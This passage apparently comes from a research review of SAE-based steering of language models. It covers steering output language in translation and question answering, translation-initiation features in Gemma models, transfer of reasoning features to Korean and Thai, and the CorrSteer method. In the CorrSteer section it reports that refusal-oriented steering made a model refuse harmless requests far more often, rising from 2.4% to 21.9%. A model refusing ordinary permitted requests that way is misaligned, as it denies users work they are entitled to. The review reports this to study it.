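Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, measured the quality of steered output more directly. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B into German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Their score for selecting features resembles the monolinguality score of Deng and colleagues, but it uses the median activation over each sentence's tokens and compares only the five target languages and English. The score also sets the steering strength.

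The steered models translated 100 English sentences into each language without being told the target language, the same kind of task that Wong and colleagues used for LangFIR and gated steering. The prompted models were given the name of the language instead of a steering vector. Zwirner and colleagues also steered with language neurons, using the method of Kojima and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs in the right language, then BLEU.

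| Model | Language | Prompting | Language neurons | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | German | 100 / 36.2 | 5 / 0.9 | 97 / 10.0 |
| | Spanish | 100 / 30.8 | 4 / 0.6 | 96 / 10.6 |
| | French | 99 / 44.3 | 14 / 2.5 | 92 / 13.9 |
| | Japanese | 99 / 24.7 | 0 / 0.1 | 98 / 5.1 |
| | Chinese | 94 / 18.4 | 3 / 0.4 | 96 / 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | German | 97 / 39.1 | 43 / 7.6 | 100 / 13.3 |
| | Spanish | 98 / 32.2 | 14 / 4.4 | 80 / 10.3 |
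| | French | 97 / 46.7 | 42 / 10.6 | 86 / 16.8 |
| | Japanese | 100 / 31.0 | 20 / 2.7 | 99 / 10.5 |
| | Chinese | 92 / 25.3 | 6 / 1.8 | 92 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 100 / 37.6 | 80 / 13.9 | 97 / 18.3 |
| | Spanish | 99 / 31.0 | 65 / 14.5 | 98 / 16.3 |
| | French | 100 / 44.0 | 58 / 18.0 | 99 / 22.6 |
| | Japanese | 94 / 24.1 | 21 / 4.3 | 85 / 8.2 |
| | Chinese | 81 / 16.6 | 1 / 5.6 | 74 / 8.7 |

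Steering with the SAE features put an average of 92% of outputs in the right language, slightly less than prompting and far more than steering with the neurons. The gap with prompting was much larger in BLEU, where the steered translations scored about a third as high as the prompted ones in the two Gemma models and about half as high in Llama 3.1 8B. The steered scores may be inflated, because Zwirner and colleagues picked the best of three features per layer by their results on this same task. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means the best of 96 candidates for each language.

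How researchers choose the features also seems to matter. A year earlier, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues searched the published labels of Gemma 2 2B's features for language names and steered with the matching features (*Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language*). On the same translation task, only 49% of outputs overall were in the right language, with 14% for German and 4% for Japanese, and BLEU stayed below 1. When the later study chose features by activation instead, German rose to 97% and Japanese to 98%. That study also used different steering strengths and searched more widely, so the use of labels may not explain the whole difference.

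### When the model translates and keeps going

Zwirner and colleagues attribute the low BLEU scores to extra text after the translation. They report that the steered models usually translated correctly but then kept writing, sometimes starting a new English sentence and sometimes repeating "2.2.2.2" until they reached the token limit.

BLEU is the geometric mean of four precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short. Each precision is the fraction of the output's sequences of one, two, three or four words that also occur in the reference translation. If a 30-word translation scores 36 and the model adds 90 words that match nothing, the output becomes four times as long with the same number of matches. Each precision then falls to about a quarter of its original value, and BLEU falls to about 9. Gemma 2 2B's German score fell from 36.2 to 10.0, so the extra text could account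 for nearly all of that loss.

Extra text after the translation probably doesn't account for all of the loss in score. The sample translations from Llama 3.1 8B also contain mistakes. A Spanish one begins "El graduó" where it should have "Se graduó", a German one has "Auf Montag" for "on Monday", and a Chinese one garbles the closing of an airport. The prompted translations of these sentences are not available for comparison, so the model might make some of the same mistakes without steering. Cutting every output at the end of the translation and scoring it again would separate the loss due to extra text from the loss due to translation mistakes.

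One would not predict from the label "German" that steering would make the model fail to stop. This may happen because steering adds the same vector at every token, including the one where the translation is complete and the model should finish. If so, it might help to turn the vector off once the translation ends, or to use it only for the first few words, after which the model might continue in German on its own.

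The extra text can also distort the language scores. In the test of Llama 3.1 8B's Chinese neurons, the classifier labeled only 1% of outputs as Chinese, yet the outputs scored 5.6 BLEU, which would be difficult without some Chinese text. A Chinese translation followed by English text may not count as Chinese when the classifier labels the whole output.

Halving the steering strength sharply reduced both BLEU and the share of outputs in the right language. Raising it to one and a half times the original increased the share substantially and BLEU slightly. The original strength was therefore not so high that it damaged the text, though a much higher strength probably would.

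### English questions, answers in another language

For question answering, Zwirner and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it English passages and questions from MLQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset, and wanted the answers in German, Spanish or Chinese. They used a different set of 100 questions for each language, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct.

| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct, all answers | Correct, answers in the right language |
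|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Steering greatly raises the scores across all answers in Spanish and Chinese. The Spanish score rises from 18% to 44% because the model answers in Spanish more often, which does not show that it is better at finding the answer. The scores across all answers are almost exactly the product of the other two columns. For prompted Spanish, 29% times 62% is 18%. Answers in the wrong language therefore received almost no credit, even though some were presumably correct answers in English.

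The last column is a better guide to quality. Steering alone scored 4 to 7 points below prompting in all three languages. Combining the two scored higher than prompting alone in Spanish but lower in German and Chinese. Zwirner and colleagues describe the quality as similar, but only 20 prompted answers were in Chinese and 29 in Spanish, too few to show that it is the same. The average gap of 6 points could be chance, or the true gap could be larger. The prompted model may also have switched language mainly on easier questions, which would raise its score.

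Prompting was also at a disadvantage in this test because Llama 3.1 8B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and the request for another language was a short note after an English passage and question. Adding the steering vector raised the share of Spanish answers from 29% to 95%. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that steering helps the model stick to a request already in the prompt. An instruction-tuned model might need less help.

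### Prompting is not a fixed standard

Even instruction-tuned models can ignore such requests. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering with 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages, where the language of the question can differ from that of the intended answer. The steering score is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of answers in the right language and their average relevance as rated by another model. If 90% are in the right language but relevance is only 0.5, the score is 64. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

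| Method | Portuguese | Average of 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 78.9 | 67.3 |
| Difference between average activations | 95.8 | 84.5 |
| Language neurons | 95.6 | 80.1 |
| The same difference, taken between SAE activations | 48.3 | 42.3 |

Here the neurons did far better than the SAE, the reverse of what Zwirner and colleagues found. But this comparison used different neurons and different SAEs, which were available for only five layers, and it combined many features instead of choosing one. Neither study settles whether features or neurons steer better in general. The plain difference in activations, which requires neither features nor neurons, worked about as well as the neurons in Portuguese.

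The prompting scores also depend on the model. When the target was English, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 7.1, because it tended to answer in the language of the question. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with questions in several other languages. When asked to answer in English, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 12% of lines, compared with 95% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% for Gemma 2 2B. Steering may therefore beat prompting in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma.

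### Knowledge, grading or damage?

If a model scores lower when steered into German, it may be less accurate in German generally, the grader may be designed for another language, or the steering may have damaged the computation. Comparing this score with the model's score when prompted to answer the same questions in German, using the same grader, can often rule out the first two explanations.

Comparing steering with prompting works well for translation. Gemma 2 2B scored 36.2 BLEU when the prompt named German, so it can translate into German that well. Nearly all its steered outputs were also in German, so writing in the wrong language can't explain the drop to 10.0. The drop must come from how the model was made to write German. However, the comparison cannot show whether steering harmed the translation itself or only the model's ability to stop. The steered model also never saw the word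 "German", which could matter. Adding the vector to a prompt that names the language would test this. When Rahmanisa and colleagues steered Portuguese neurons with the language named in the prompt, BLEU changed far less.

Restricting the MLQA test to answers in the right language largely removes the grading problem, but leaves too few prompted answers to detect moderate damage. There is also no score for ordinary English answers, so the results can't show how much the model loses by answering in Spanish, whichever method is used.

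Sterz and colleagues show more clearly that steering can reduce accuracy, though the vectors they tested don't come from an SAE. They asked questions in one language and wanted answers in the same language, so steering only had to reinforce what the model would normally do. One existing method, language steering at inference (LSI), lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 52.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.8% to 51.0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the share of lines in the right language rose slightly in both. The questions, language and grader were unchanged, so steering must have caused the loss.

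Their own method, ReCoVeR, averages a language's activations on parallel sentences and subtracts the average over all languages. On translated four-option MMLU questions, it changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points in five languages. But on the open questions where LSI had reduced accuracy, ReCoVeR also reduced it, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

A change in accuracy may also have nothing to do with the language a vector is named after. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares language vectors with random directions of the same size on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Steering with a language's own vector gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, which was 3.5 points higher than the 62.4% from a random direction. The nearest language's vector gave 63.6% and the farthest language's vector 62.1%. Studies of single SAE features need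 the same comparison with random directions.

In a fuller test, the model would answer the same few hundred questions under four conditions: in English without steering, with a request for Spanish, with a Spanish feature turned up, and with both. Translating all the answers into English before grading would keep answers in the expected language from having an advantage. If the scores were 75% in English, 65% with the request and 58% with the feature, about 10 points of the loss would come from answering in Spanish and 7 from steering. Zwirner and colleagues also suggest examining the features' causal effects directly, which could show where such a loss begins.

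### SAEs trained on 21 languages

Some of the lost quality may come from using SAEs trained mainly on English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using pairs of SAEs with the same architecture and settings. In each pair, one SAE is trained on Wikipedia text in 21 languages and the other on the same amount of English Wikipedia text.

This steering test is harder than Zwirner and colleagues' test. The model receives an English sentence and a request, written in a language such as German, to translate it. A steering vector pushes the output towards another language, such as Russian. The vector is the target language's average SAE activations minus those of the other languages, so it changes many features at once. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the target language, then spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works across scripts, then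 COMET, a learned score for translation quality.

| SAE | Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 23 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 languages | 54 / 24.8 / 73.6 | 24 / 19.7 / 58.2 | 58 / 16.1 / 66.3 | 57 / 22.5 / 73.3 |
| English only | 52 / 24.9 / 73.2 | 22 / 18.9 / 55.3 | 62 / 12.2 / 60.4 | 61 / 21.0 / 71.6 |
| Earlier public SAEs | 45 / 15.7 / 61.8 | 25 / 12.5 / 44.2 | 0 / 0.0 / 9.7 | 0 / 0.0 / 2.7 |

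At layer 14 of Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAE and the English-only SAE both scored 9 spBLEU points above the earlier public SAE, so something other than multilingual text must explain most of that improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, multilingual training raised spBLEU by 3.9 points at layer 13 and 1.5 at layer 15, but slightly fewer outputs were in the right language. On summaries at layer 14 of Gemma-2-9B, the earlier SAE did better on both language and similarity of meaning.

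Without steering, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B scored about 31 spBLEU when translating into the language of the request. This is only a rough ceiling for the steered models, which had to translate into a language other than that of the request. Multilingual training narrowed the gap between the steered score and this ceiling from 10.2 points to 8.7 in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, but left it at about 6.5 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 14.

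### A rule for choosing the layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a way to choose the layer before any steering. Each language gets a vector, its average activation minus the average over the other languages. The rule correlates these vectors with one another and uses the eigenvalues λ of the resulting table, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of its independent axes. The share of the largest is

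f = λ_max / Σλ

The paper calls f multilinguality and 1 − f separability. Multilinguality would be 1 if all the vectors lay along one line and 1/21 if they were all uncorrelated. The paper looks for layers where both measures are about 0.5, on the idea that the model needs shared structure to keep the text fluent and separate structure to tell the languages apart.

However, f may not measure shared structure. The vectors can't all point the same way, because each is a difference from the other languages, and with suitable weights they add up to zero. A high f therefore means the languages lie along one axis, with some at each end. English could be at one end and the other 20 languages at the other, and f would then mainly measure how strongly a layer separates English from the rest.

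The rule had some success as a practical guide. It picked layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Among the five layers tested in each model, layers 14 and 15 gave good combinations of language control and quality. The rule can also save computation, since it needs only the model's own activations. But it did not indicate that layer 14 would be much better than layer 23. With Gemma-2-9B's earlier public SAEs, layer 32, which the rule did not pick, did better than layer 23 on all three translation measures.

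The experiments used one steering strength for all layers of a model, which makes the layers harder to compare. *CLaS-Bench* found that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with plain activation differences required greater strength in later layers, so some late layers may have done badly because the strength was wrong for them. This might also help explain why Chou and colleagues, who used a separate strength for each feature, got their best results in much later layers of Gemma 2 9B.

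Steering with the earlier public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B almost never produced the intended language here, which the paper attributes to poor separation between languages. Yet Zwirner and colleagues used SAEs from the same collection to put 97% to 99% of the same model's outputs in German, Spanish or French, steering with one feature at a time. Those SAEs evidently contain directions that can control the language. Steering with the same single features on prompts written in a rival language would show whether the failure came from the mixture of many features, the fixed steering strength or the harder task.

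## Searching for features by their effect on translation and reasoning

Most of the experiments so far began with a language and looked for its features. Researchers can also begin with a task score, look for the features that change it, and read their labels afterwards. This can find features that matter for translation even if their labels mention neither languages nor translation. But many features will be active whenever a model does well, even though they don't contribute to the result, so the search needs good controls.

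### A translation switch in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 2B sometimes replies to a translation request in English, with a comment on the text or advice about its subject. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make the instruction-tuned version of the model start translating. Using 98 English sentences with Chinese translations, they checked which features were active on three tokens: the last token of the source text, the name of the target language and the last token of the prompt. They kept 1,004 candidates, each active on at least one of these tokens in 60% of the examples.

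They cut these to 45 with a consistency test. For each candidate, they set the activation to a high value and recorded how the SAE's reconstruction changed. They kept the features whose change had an alignment score above 0.95 with the main direction of change among the candidates in the same layer. They report that these features affected translation far more than the rest. For English to Chinese, amplifying one of them raised COMET, a learned score for translation quality, from 73.6 to 78.0 and reduced the share of unfaithful outputs from 19% to 10%. Amplifying the same feature also helped with translation into Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

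The consistency test reveals little about what a feature does because the decoder is linear. Changing feature i's activation from fᵢ to a changes the reconstruction by (a − fᵢ)dᵢ, which lies along dᵢ in every sentence, whatever the feature does. Comparing the changes for different features shows only whether their directions are similar.

### Twenty-two candidates, one clear effect

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* repeats the search in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with four combinations of languages:

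- English to Chinese, with the instruction in English
- Chinese to English, with the instruction in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with the instruction in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with the instruction in English

A feature that passes in all four settings is unlikely to depend on English text or on one direction of translation. Between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting in Gemma 2, and between 45 and 206 in Gemma 3. By coincidence, 22 features passed in all four in each model.

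The study then tested the 22 features one at a time on 862 other examples, either doubling the feature's activation on the last token of the prompt or setting it to zero. A feature that starts translation should raise COMET when doubled and lower it when set to zero. The table shows the change in COMET for some of the features, first when doubled and then when set to zero.

| Feature | English → Chinese | Chinese → English | Chinese → Japanese, Chinese instruction | Chinese → Japanese, English instruction |
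|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, 5717 | +4.6 / −5.9 | +2.3 / −0.5 | +5.2 / −4.0 | +3.7 / −4.8 |
| Gemma 2, layer 8, 2024 | −0.1 / +0.4 | −0.1 / +0.6 | −0.6 / +0.6 | −0.1 / +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, layer 24, 8119 | +1.8 / −3.1 | −1.1 / +0.8 | +1.0 / −1.9 | +0.9 / −1.4 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, 348 | −2.0 / −8.8 | −19.7 / +3.0 | −4.5 / −8.7 | −8.7 / −12.1 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, 14186 | +1.7 / −9.1 | −5.7 / +1.6 | −3.6 / −5.7 | −1.3 / −7.6 |
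| Gemma 3, layer 20, 2456 | +1.4 / −3.3 | +1.5 / −3.5 | +2.2 / −3.8 | +0.6 / −4.2 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, 273 | −3.1 / −19.7 | −1.4 / −10.5 | −2.1 / −17.9 | −6.4 / −18.7 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, 11066 | +0.6 / −0.6 | +0.7 / −1.3 | +1.0 / −0.5 | +0.8 / −2.0 |

The study concludes that one feature per model has the expected effect, 5717 in Gemma 2 and 2456 in Gemma 3. It tested both in 23 settings that also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling feature 5717 raised COMET in every setting, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and setting the feature to zero always lowered the score. Doubling feature 2456 raised COMET in 22 settings, by at most 2.5 points. Gemma 3 had less room to improve, since it started 8 to 18 points above Gemma 2 in almost every setting.

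The other 21 candidates are a matched control because they passed the same selection on the same examples. A second control uses the 20 Gemma 2 features that passed for English to Chinese but not in all four settings. Doubling the best of these raised COMET by 0.65 for English to Chinese, compared with 4.6 for feature 5717.

The two features that Wu and colleagues singled out in Gemma 2 are not among the 42 that the reproduction found for English to Chinese. The studies may have used different dictionaries. Wu and colleagues describe theirs as trained on the residual stream in one place but refer to MLP layers in another. If the dictionaries differ, the feature numbers are not comparable.

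### Starting to translate, or translating better?

The label "translation initiation" comes from the feature's effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* tests the label by counting outputs that a language-identification program did not accept as being in the target language. When Gemma 2 translated from English to Chinese, 36% of outputs failed this check normally, 22% failed with feature 5717 doubled, and 53% failed with it set to zero.

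These counts can explain the whole loss in Gemma 2. Setting the feature to zero lowered the average COMET score by 5.85 points and added 17.3 failures per 100 outputs, a loss of about 34 points per added failure. This loss per failure is between 31 and 35 points in all four settings, as expected if the feature only affected whether the model translates.

In Gemma 3, the same calculation gives 42 points per failure for English to Chinese but roughly 90 to 110 in the other three settings. A failed translation cannot lose that many points when the model's average score is only about 77. Setting feature 2456 to zero must therefore also have harmed outputs that passed the language check. Those outputs may include bad translations, or comments and summaries written in the target language, and reading a sample would show which.

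The study also tested whether doubling feature 5717 changes Gemma 2's performance on summarisation or on finding names in text. The changes were small, but the model could hardly do either task even without the doubling. Its Arabic summaries scored 0.007 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1, and its best score in any language was 0.131. Doubling the feature therefore could not have lowered these scores much. The study did not set the feature to zero on these tasks, which would be a better way to learn whether they depend on it.

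### The other candidates

Most of the remaining Gemma 2 candidates changed COMET by less than 2 points, in no consistent direction. They may recur only because every prompt has the same form, an instruction followed by a text. By contrast, setting the three late-layer features in the table to zero lowered COMET when the output was in Chinese or Japanese and raised it when the output was in English. Doubling them did the most harm in English.

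This pattern suggests that some features favour Chinese or Japanese output over English, which fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that Gemma 3 4B settles on a specific target language in its late layers. If some features do favour particular languages, the search discarded language-related features with large effects on translation, because it selected for features that work in every language. The evidence is thin, since only one of the four settings has English as the target. Doubling feature 348 also lowered scores in Chinese and Japanese, so doubling it may damage text in any language.

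Feature 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 has the largest effect of any feature when set to zero, but doubling it also does harm. The model may need it near its normal level for any kind of text. Testing it on English summaries would show whether the damage is specific to translation.

The claim that only one feature per model works as a switch is also less well supported for Gemma 3. Six other candidates, including feature 11066 in layer 18, changed COMET scores in the expected direction in all eight tests. Their effects were mostly smaller, but for Chinese to Japanese with an English instruction, doubling feature 11066 helped slightly more than doubling feature 2456. The interventions changed one feature at a time, so several weaker features could together have as large an effect as the strongest one.

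### Moving features from English to Korean

A feature found through translation scores may not help with other tasks. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features that help a model reason. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B solve more mathematics problems in English than in Korean or Thai. The researchers hypothesized that the models have the necessary computations but activate them too weakly in languages where they perform worse.

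For English and Korean, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the problems that the model solves in English but gets wrong in Korean.
2. For each token the model writes, note the most active SAE feature in layer 20.
3. Keep the features that come top somewhere in the English solutions and never in the Korean ones.
4. Rank them by the number of English solutions in which they appear. Discard the top half, which Song and colleagues expect to reflect common patterns of text, and the bottom tenth.
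5. While the model answers in Korean, add the vector α Σ w_f d_f to the residual stream at every token it writes. Here w_f is the feature's mean activation on correct English answers minus its mean on correct Korean ones.

The high-resource languages were English and Spanish, and the other languages were Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili. The tests were MATH500 (harder mathematics), MGSM (school mathematics) and a set of psychology questions with ten options each. The table shows accuracy before and after steering with the English features.

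| Model and test | English, unsteered | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH500 | 56.9 | 48.2 → 49.2 | 49.2 → 52.4 | 48.2 → 51.8 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, MGSM | 89.6 | 78.4 → 82.4 | 76.4 → 78.4 | – | 75.6 → 79.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, psychology | 57.3 | 32.7 → 33.3 | 17.7 → 23.3 | 40.7 → 42.4 | 8.3 → 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 73.6 | 60.8 → 63.7 | 65.0 → 66.6 | 63.7 → 66.6 | – |
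| Qwen2.5 7B, MGSM | 95.2 | 80.4 → 82.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | – | 15.2 → 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, psychology | 59.9 | 39.4 → 41.6 | 42.5 → 44.1 | 49.5 → 53.1 | 15.3 → 17.4 |

Every score rose, as did all 20 scores with Spanish features. Song and colleagues say that steering closes 25% to 33% of the gap to the stronger language. These figures match the averages for Gemma 2 9B on the two mathematics tests. In that model, the English features closed only 2% to 14% of the gap on the psychology questions.

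Many of the individual gains are only a few problems. The MATH500 set used here has 311 problems, so the Korean gain in Gemma is 10 problems and the Thai gain is 3. The method also uses correct answers from the benchmark to find its features, so a test on other problems would be more convincing.

Steering may have raised some scores without improving the model's reasoning. Gemma's 8.3% on the Swahili psychology questions is below the 10% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably missing or in a form the grader couldn't read. Steering could raise that score by making the model finish its answers properly. Answers also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which a model reaches sooner in a language that its tokenizer splits into many pieces.

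### Sufficient, necessary and specific

Song and colleagues define three tests for a set of features. The set is sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in the weaker language. It is necessary if suppressing it makes reasoning worse in the stronger language. It is specific if random features, or features that the selection excluded, do not have the same effect. They use "sufficient" and "necessary" to describe partial effects, not in the logical sense.

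The next table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on MATH500. Each column uses the features selected for its language, but the questions in the last three rows are in English.

| Intervention | Thai set | Korean set | Vietnamese set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Add selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Add random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| Add the most frequent candidates | 46.0 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
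| Add the selected vector with its sign reversed | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 |
| English questions: none | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| English questions: suppress selected features | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| English questions: suppress random features | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

Only the Korean set clearly passes all three tests. Adding it raised the Korean score by 3.2 points, while adding random features lowered the score by 2.4. Suppressing the set lowered the English score by 6.8 points, compared with 1.8 for random features.

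For Vietnamese, random features raised the score slightly more than the selected ones did, so the gain was not specific to the selected set. For Thai, adding the selected features gave a score only 1.4 points higher than adding random ones, and suppressing them gave a score 1.1 points lower than suppressing random ones, a difference of about four problems each time. Song and colleagues conclude that the controls do not reproduce either effect, which is too strong for Vietnamese. Repeating the control with many random sets would show how much such scores vary.

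### A language, a reasoning step or both?

The selection method compares correct English solutions with incorrect Korean ones, so the two groups differ in language as well as correctness. It could therefore select a feature for the word "the" as easily as a feature for a useful step in arithmetic.

Song and colleagues examined the 28 features in the English–Korean set. Three were active only on English words ("of", "the" and "to"). The other 25 were active in both languages, some on words with related meanings. For example, one was active on "per" and on the slash in rates such as "km/h". They conclude that the features mostly encode reasoning concepts that do not depend on the language.

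A feature that is active in both languages can still carry a language signal. One feature peaks at 63.6 on English text but at only 28.0 on Korean text, where its top word means "need". Song and colleagues take such differences as evidence that Korean activates the reasoning too weakly, but a feature that combined the concept of need with a preference for English would show the same difference.

In 37 of 40 settings, the share of sentences in the intended language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the models did not generally improve by switching to English. With Spanish features, however, Gemma's share of Vietnamese sentences on MATH500 fell from 99.0% to 89.7%, and its share of Thai sentences fell from 97.6% to 93.1%. Those feature sets seem to carry some language signal as well as whatever helps the reasoning.

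The features also transfer to other languages. On MGSM, the set selected for Korean raised Gemma's Bengali score from 75.6% to 78.8%, while a set selected for Bengali raised it to 81.2%. The sets may share reasoning features, but they may also share a signal for English, since both come from English solutions. A language signal alone may help with mathematics too. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, a language's own vector gave higher MGSM scores than a random direction.

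Comparing correct and incorrect solutions within one language would remove this ambiguity. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) does this by correlating features with correctness separately for each model and language. However, it trains its SAEs on embeddings that a separate model, LaBSE, produces from the written reasoning. The features describe good solutions, but they are not directions in the model that wrote those solutions, so researchers cannot ablate them there. Making the same comparison on Gemma's own activations, separately in Korean and English, would show whether the same features correlate with correct solutions in both languages.

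### Correlation with success in CorrSteer

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, ICML 2026) searches for features that are more active when a model answers correctly, though only on English tasks. The study ran Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task, recorded every feature's activation on the tokens the model wrote, and calculated the correlation r between that activation and whether the answer was right. The main version of the method takes the feature with the highest r in each layer and adds its direction at every token the model writes, with a strength equal to the feature's average activation on successful answers.

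One of the tasks was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where success means refusing. The features selected for Gemma 2 2B include number 3311 in layer 22, which has a correlation of 0.746 and the label "references to food and culinary experiences". The label for the selected feature in layer 1 is about semicolons, and the one in layer 2 is about worship and its symbols. Other labels look more relevant, such as "negative sentiments or refusals" in layer 25.

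The food label may be wrong. Neuronpedia, the public website of SAE features, has two other automatic labels for feature 3311. One describes the pronoun "I" and the words "'m" and "is", and the other describes the expression of thoughts and feelings. Refusals often begin with words such as "I cannot" or "I am unable", so a feature for "I" would naturally be active on them, which would explain the correlation.

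A feature for "I" could correlate strongly with refusal without causing any refusals. If the model refuses 46% of requests, and the feature is active in every refusal and in a quarter of the other answers, its correlation with refusal is about 0.76. In Gemma 2 2B, the highest correlation in each layer from 1 to 25 was between 0.69 and 0.78. These correlations would be easy to explain if many of the features respond to the words of a refusal that the model has already begun.

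Results from steering with single features support this caution. The most correlated feature on the list is in layer 7, and its label, about the rejection of arguments in court cases, sounds relevant to refusal. But steering with that feature alone left Gemma's average refusal rate at 46.6%, the same as without steering. Steering with one feature per layer raised it to 73.8%. Cho and colleagues do not report a refusal rate for steering with the food feature alone, so that feature may contribute to this rise, have no effect or lower the refusal rate.

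The steered model also refused more harmless requests. In one run at normal strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46% to 60%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 2.4% to 21.9%. Together, the features seem to make the model more likely to refuse in general, which fits their correlation with the wording of refusals.

### What the shuffled labels and random features establish

Cho and colleagues ran two controls on Gemma 2 2B with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first, they shuffled the record of which answers were correct and repeated the procedure. Only layer 1 then had a feature with a positive correlation above their threshold, and that correlation was just 0.038. In the second, they replaced the selected features with random ones from the same layers. The last column of the table gives the accuracy when the model could only answer A, B, C or D.

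| Gemma 2 2B on MMLU | Free answer | Answer limited to A–D |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| Selected features | 55.5% | – |
| Shuffled record of correct answers | 6.2% | 28.6% |
| Random features | 6.3% | 28.7% |

The controls show that the choice of features matters on MMLU and that adding an arbitrary direction does not improve the score. They don't show this for HarmBench, where Cho and colleagues report neither control. Because both controls replace the whole set of features at once, they cannot show that any individual feature matters, regardless of its correlation.

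Both controls broke the model, which makes them a poor baseline. A random feature is inactive on most text, so its average activation on correct answers should be close to zero, and adding it at that strength should do very little. The collapse to 6% suggests that the control used a much larger strength. A fairer comparison would use random features that change the vectors as much as the selected ones do, on both HarmBench and MMLU.

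The table also suggests that the selected features mainly affect the form of the answer. Limiting the unsteered model to the four letters raised its score to 55.4%. Steering reached 56.3% in the same run, so at most about one point of its gain came from anything other than a valid answer format.

The labels do not show which features fix the format. When Cho and colleagues removed all 11 features with labels about punctuation, code or other formatting, the model still reached 55.1% with the remaining 14, whose labels are about subjects such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. These 14 may add knowledge that happens to raise the score about as much as a valid format does, but more plausibly they also make the model answer with a letter.

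### Translation features with labels about cars and concert halls

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* does not list labels for its candidates, but four of the 42 features it found for English to Chinese in Gemma 2 also appear in CorrSteer's lists. Both studies used SAEs with 16,384 features per layer from the same public collection. CorrSteer lists about seven features per layer, so unrelated numbering systems would produce only about 0.02 matches on average. The four matches are therefore almost certainly the same features in both studies.

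| Feature in Gemma 2 2B | Subject of its label | CorrSteer task and correlation | Change in COMET when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, 15089 | Achievements and collaboration | Questions testing social bias, 0.166 | −0.9 to +0.3 |
| Layer 5, 697 | Prices and economic relationships | School mathematics, 0.193 | −0.2 |
| Layer 6, 13460 | Car safety and regulation | School mathematics, 0.219 | −0.7 to −0.2 |
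| Layer 8, 2024 | Performance venues and cultural institutions | School mathematics, 0.210 | −0.6 to −0.1 |

Feature 2024 was active on more than 60% of the translation examples, and its average activation on correctly solved school mathematics problems was 14.4. Few of these examples or problems can be about concert halls, so the label does not describe much of the text on which the feature is active. The feature's frequency and correlation were also poor guides to its effect on translation, since doubling its activation hardly changed the translations.

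These four features provide evidence about labels rather than languages. None of CorrSteer's results are evidence that language features affect reasoning, because all its tasks are in English. The Korean set in Gemma 2 9B affects mathematics, but nobody has separated its language signal from its reasoning content.

The three late-layer features in Gemma 2 2B are the best candidates for language features with a measured effect on a task, but that task is translation, where the output language matters by definition. Doubling these features, or setting them to zero, while the model writes a story in English or Chinese would show whether they control the output language outside translation. Repeating both interventions on mathematics problems in the two languages, and scoring only the final number, would show whether the features affect anything other than the output language.

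## What a feature's label covers, tested on Serbian, Russian and English

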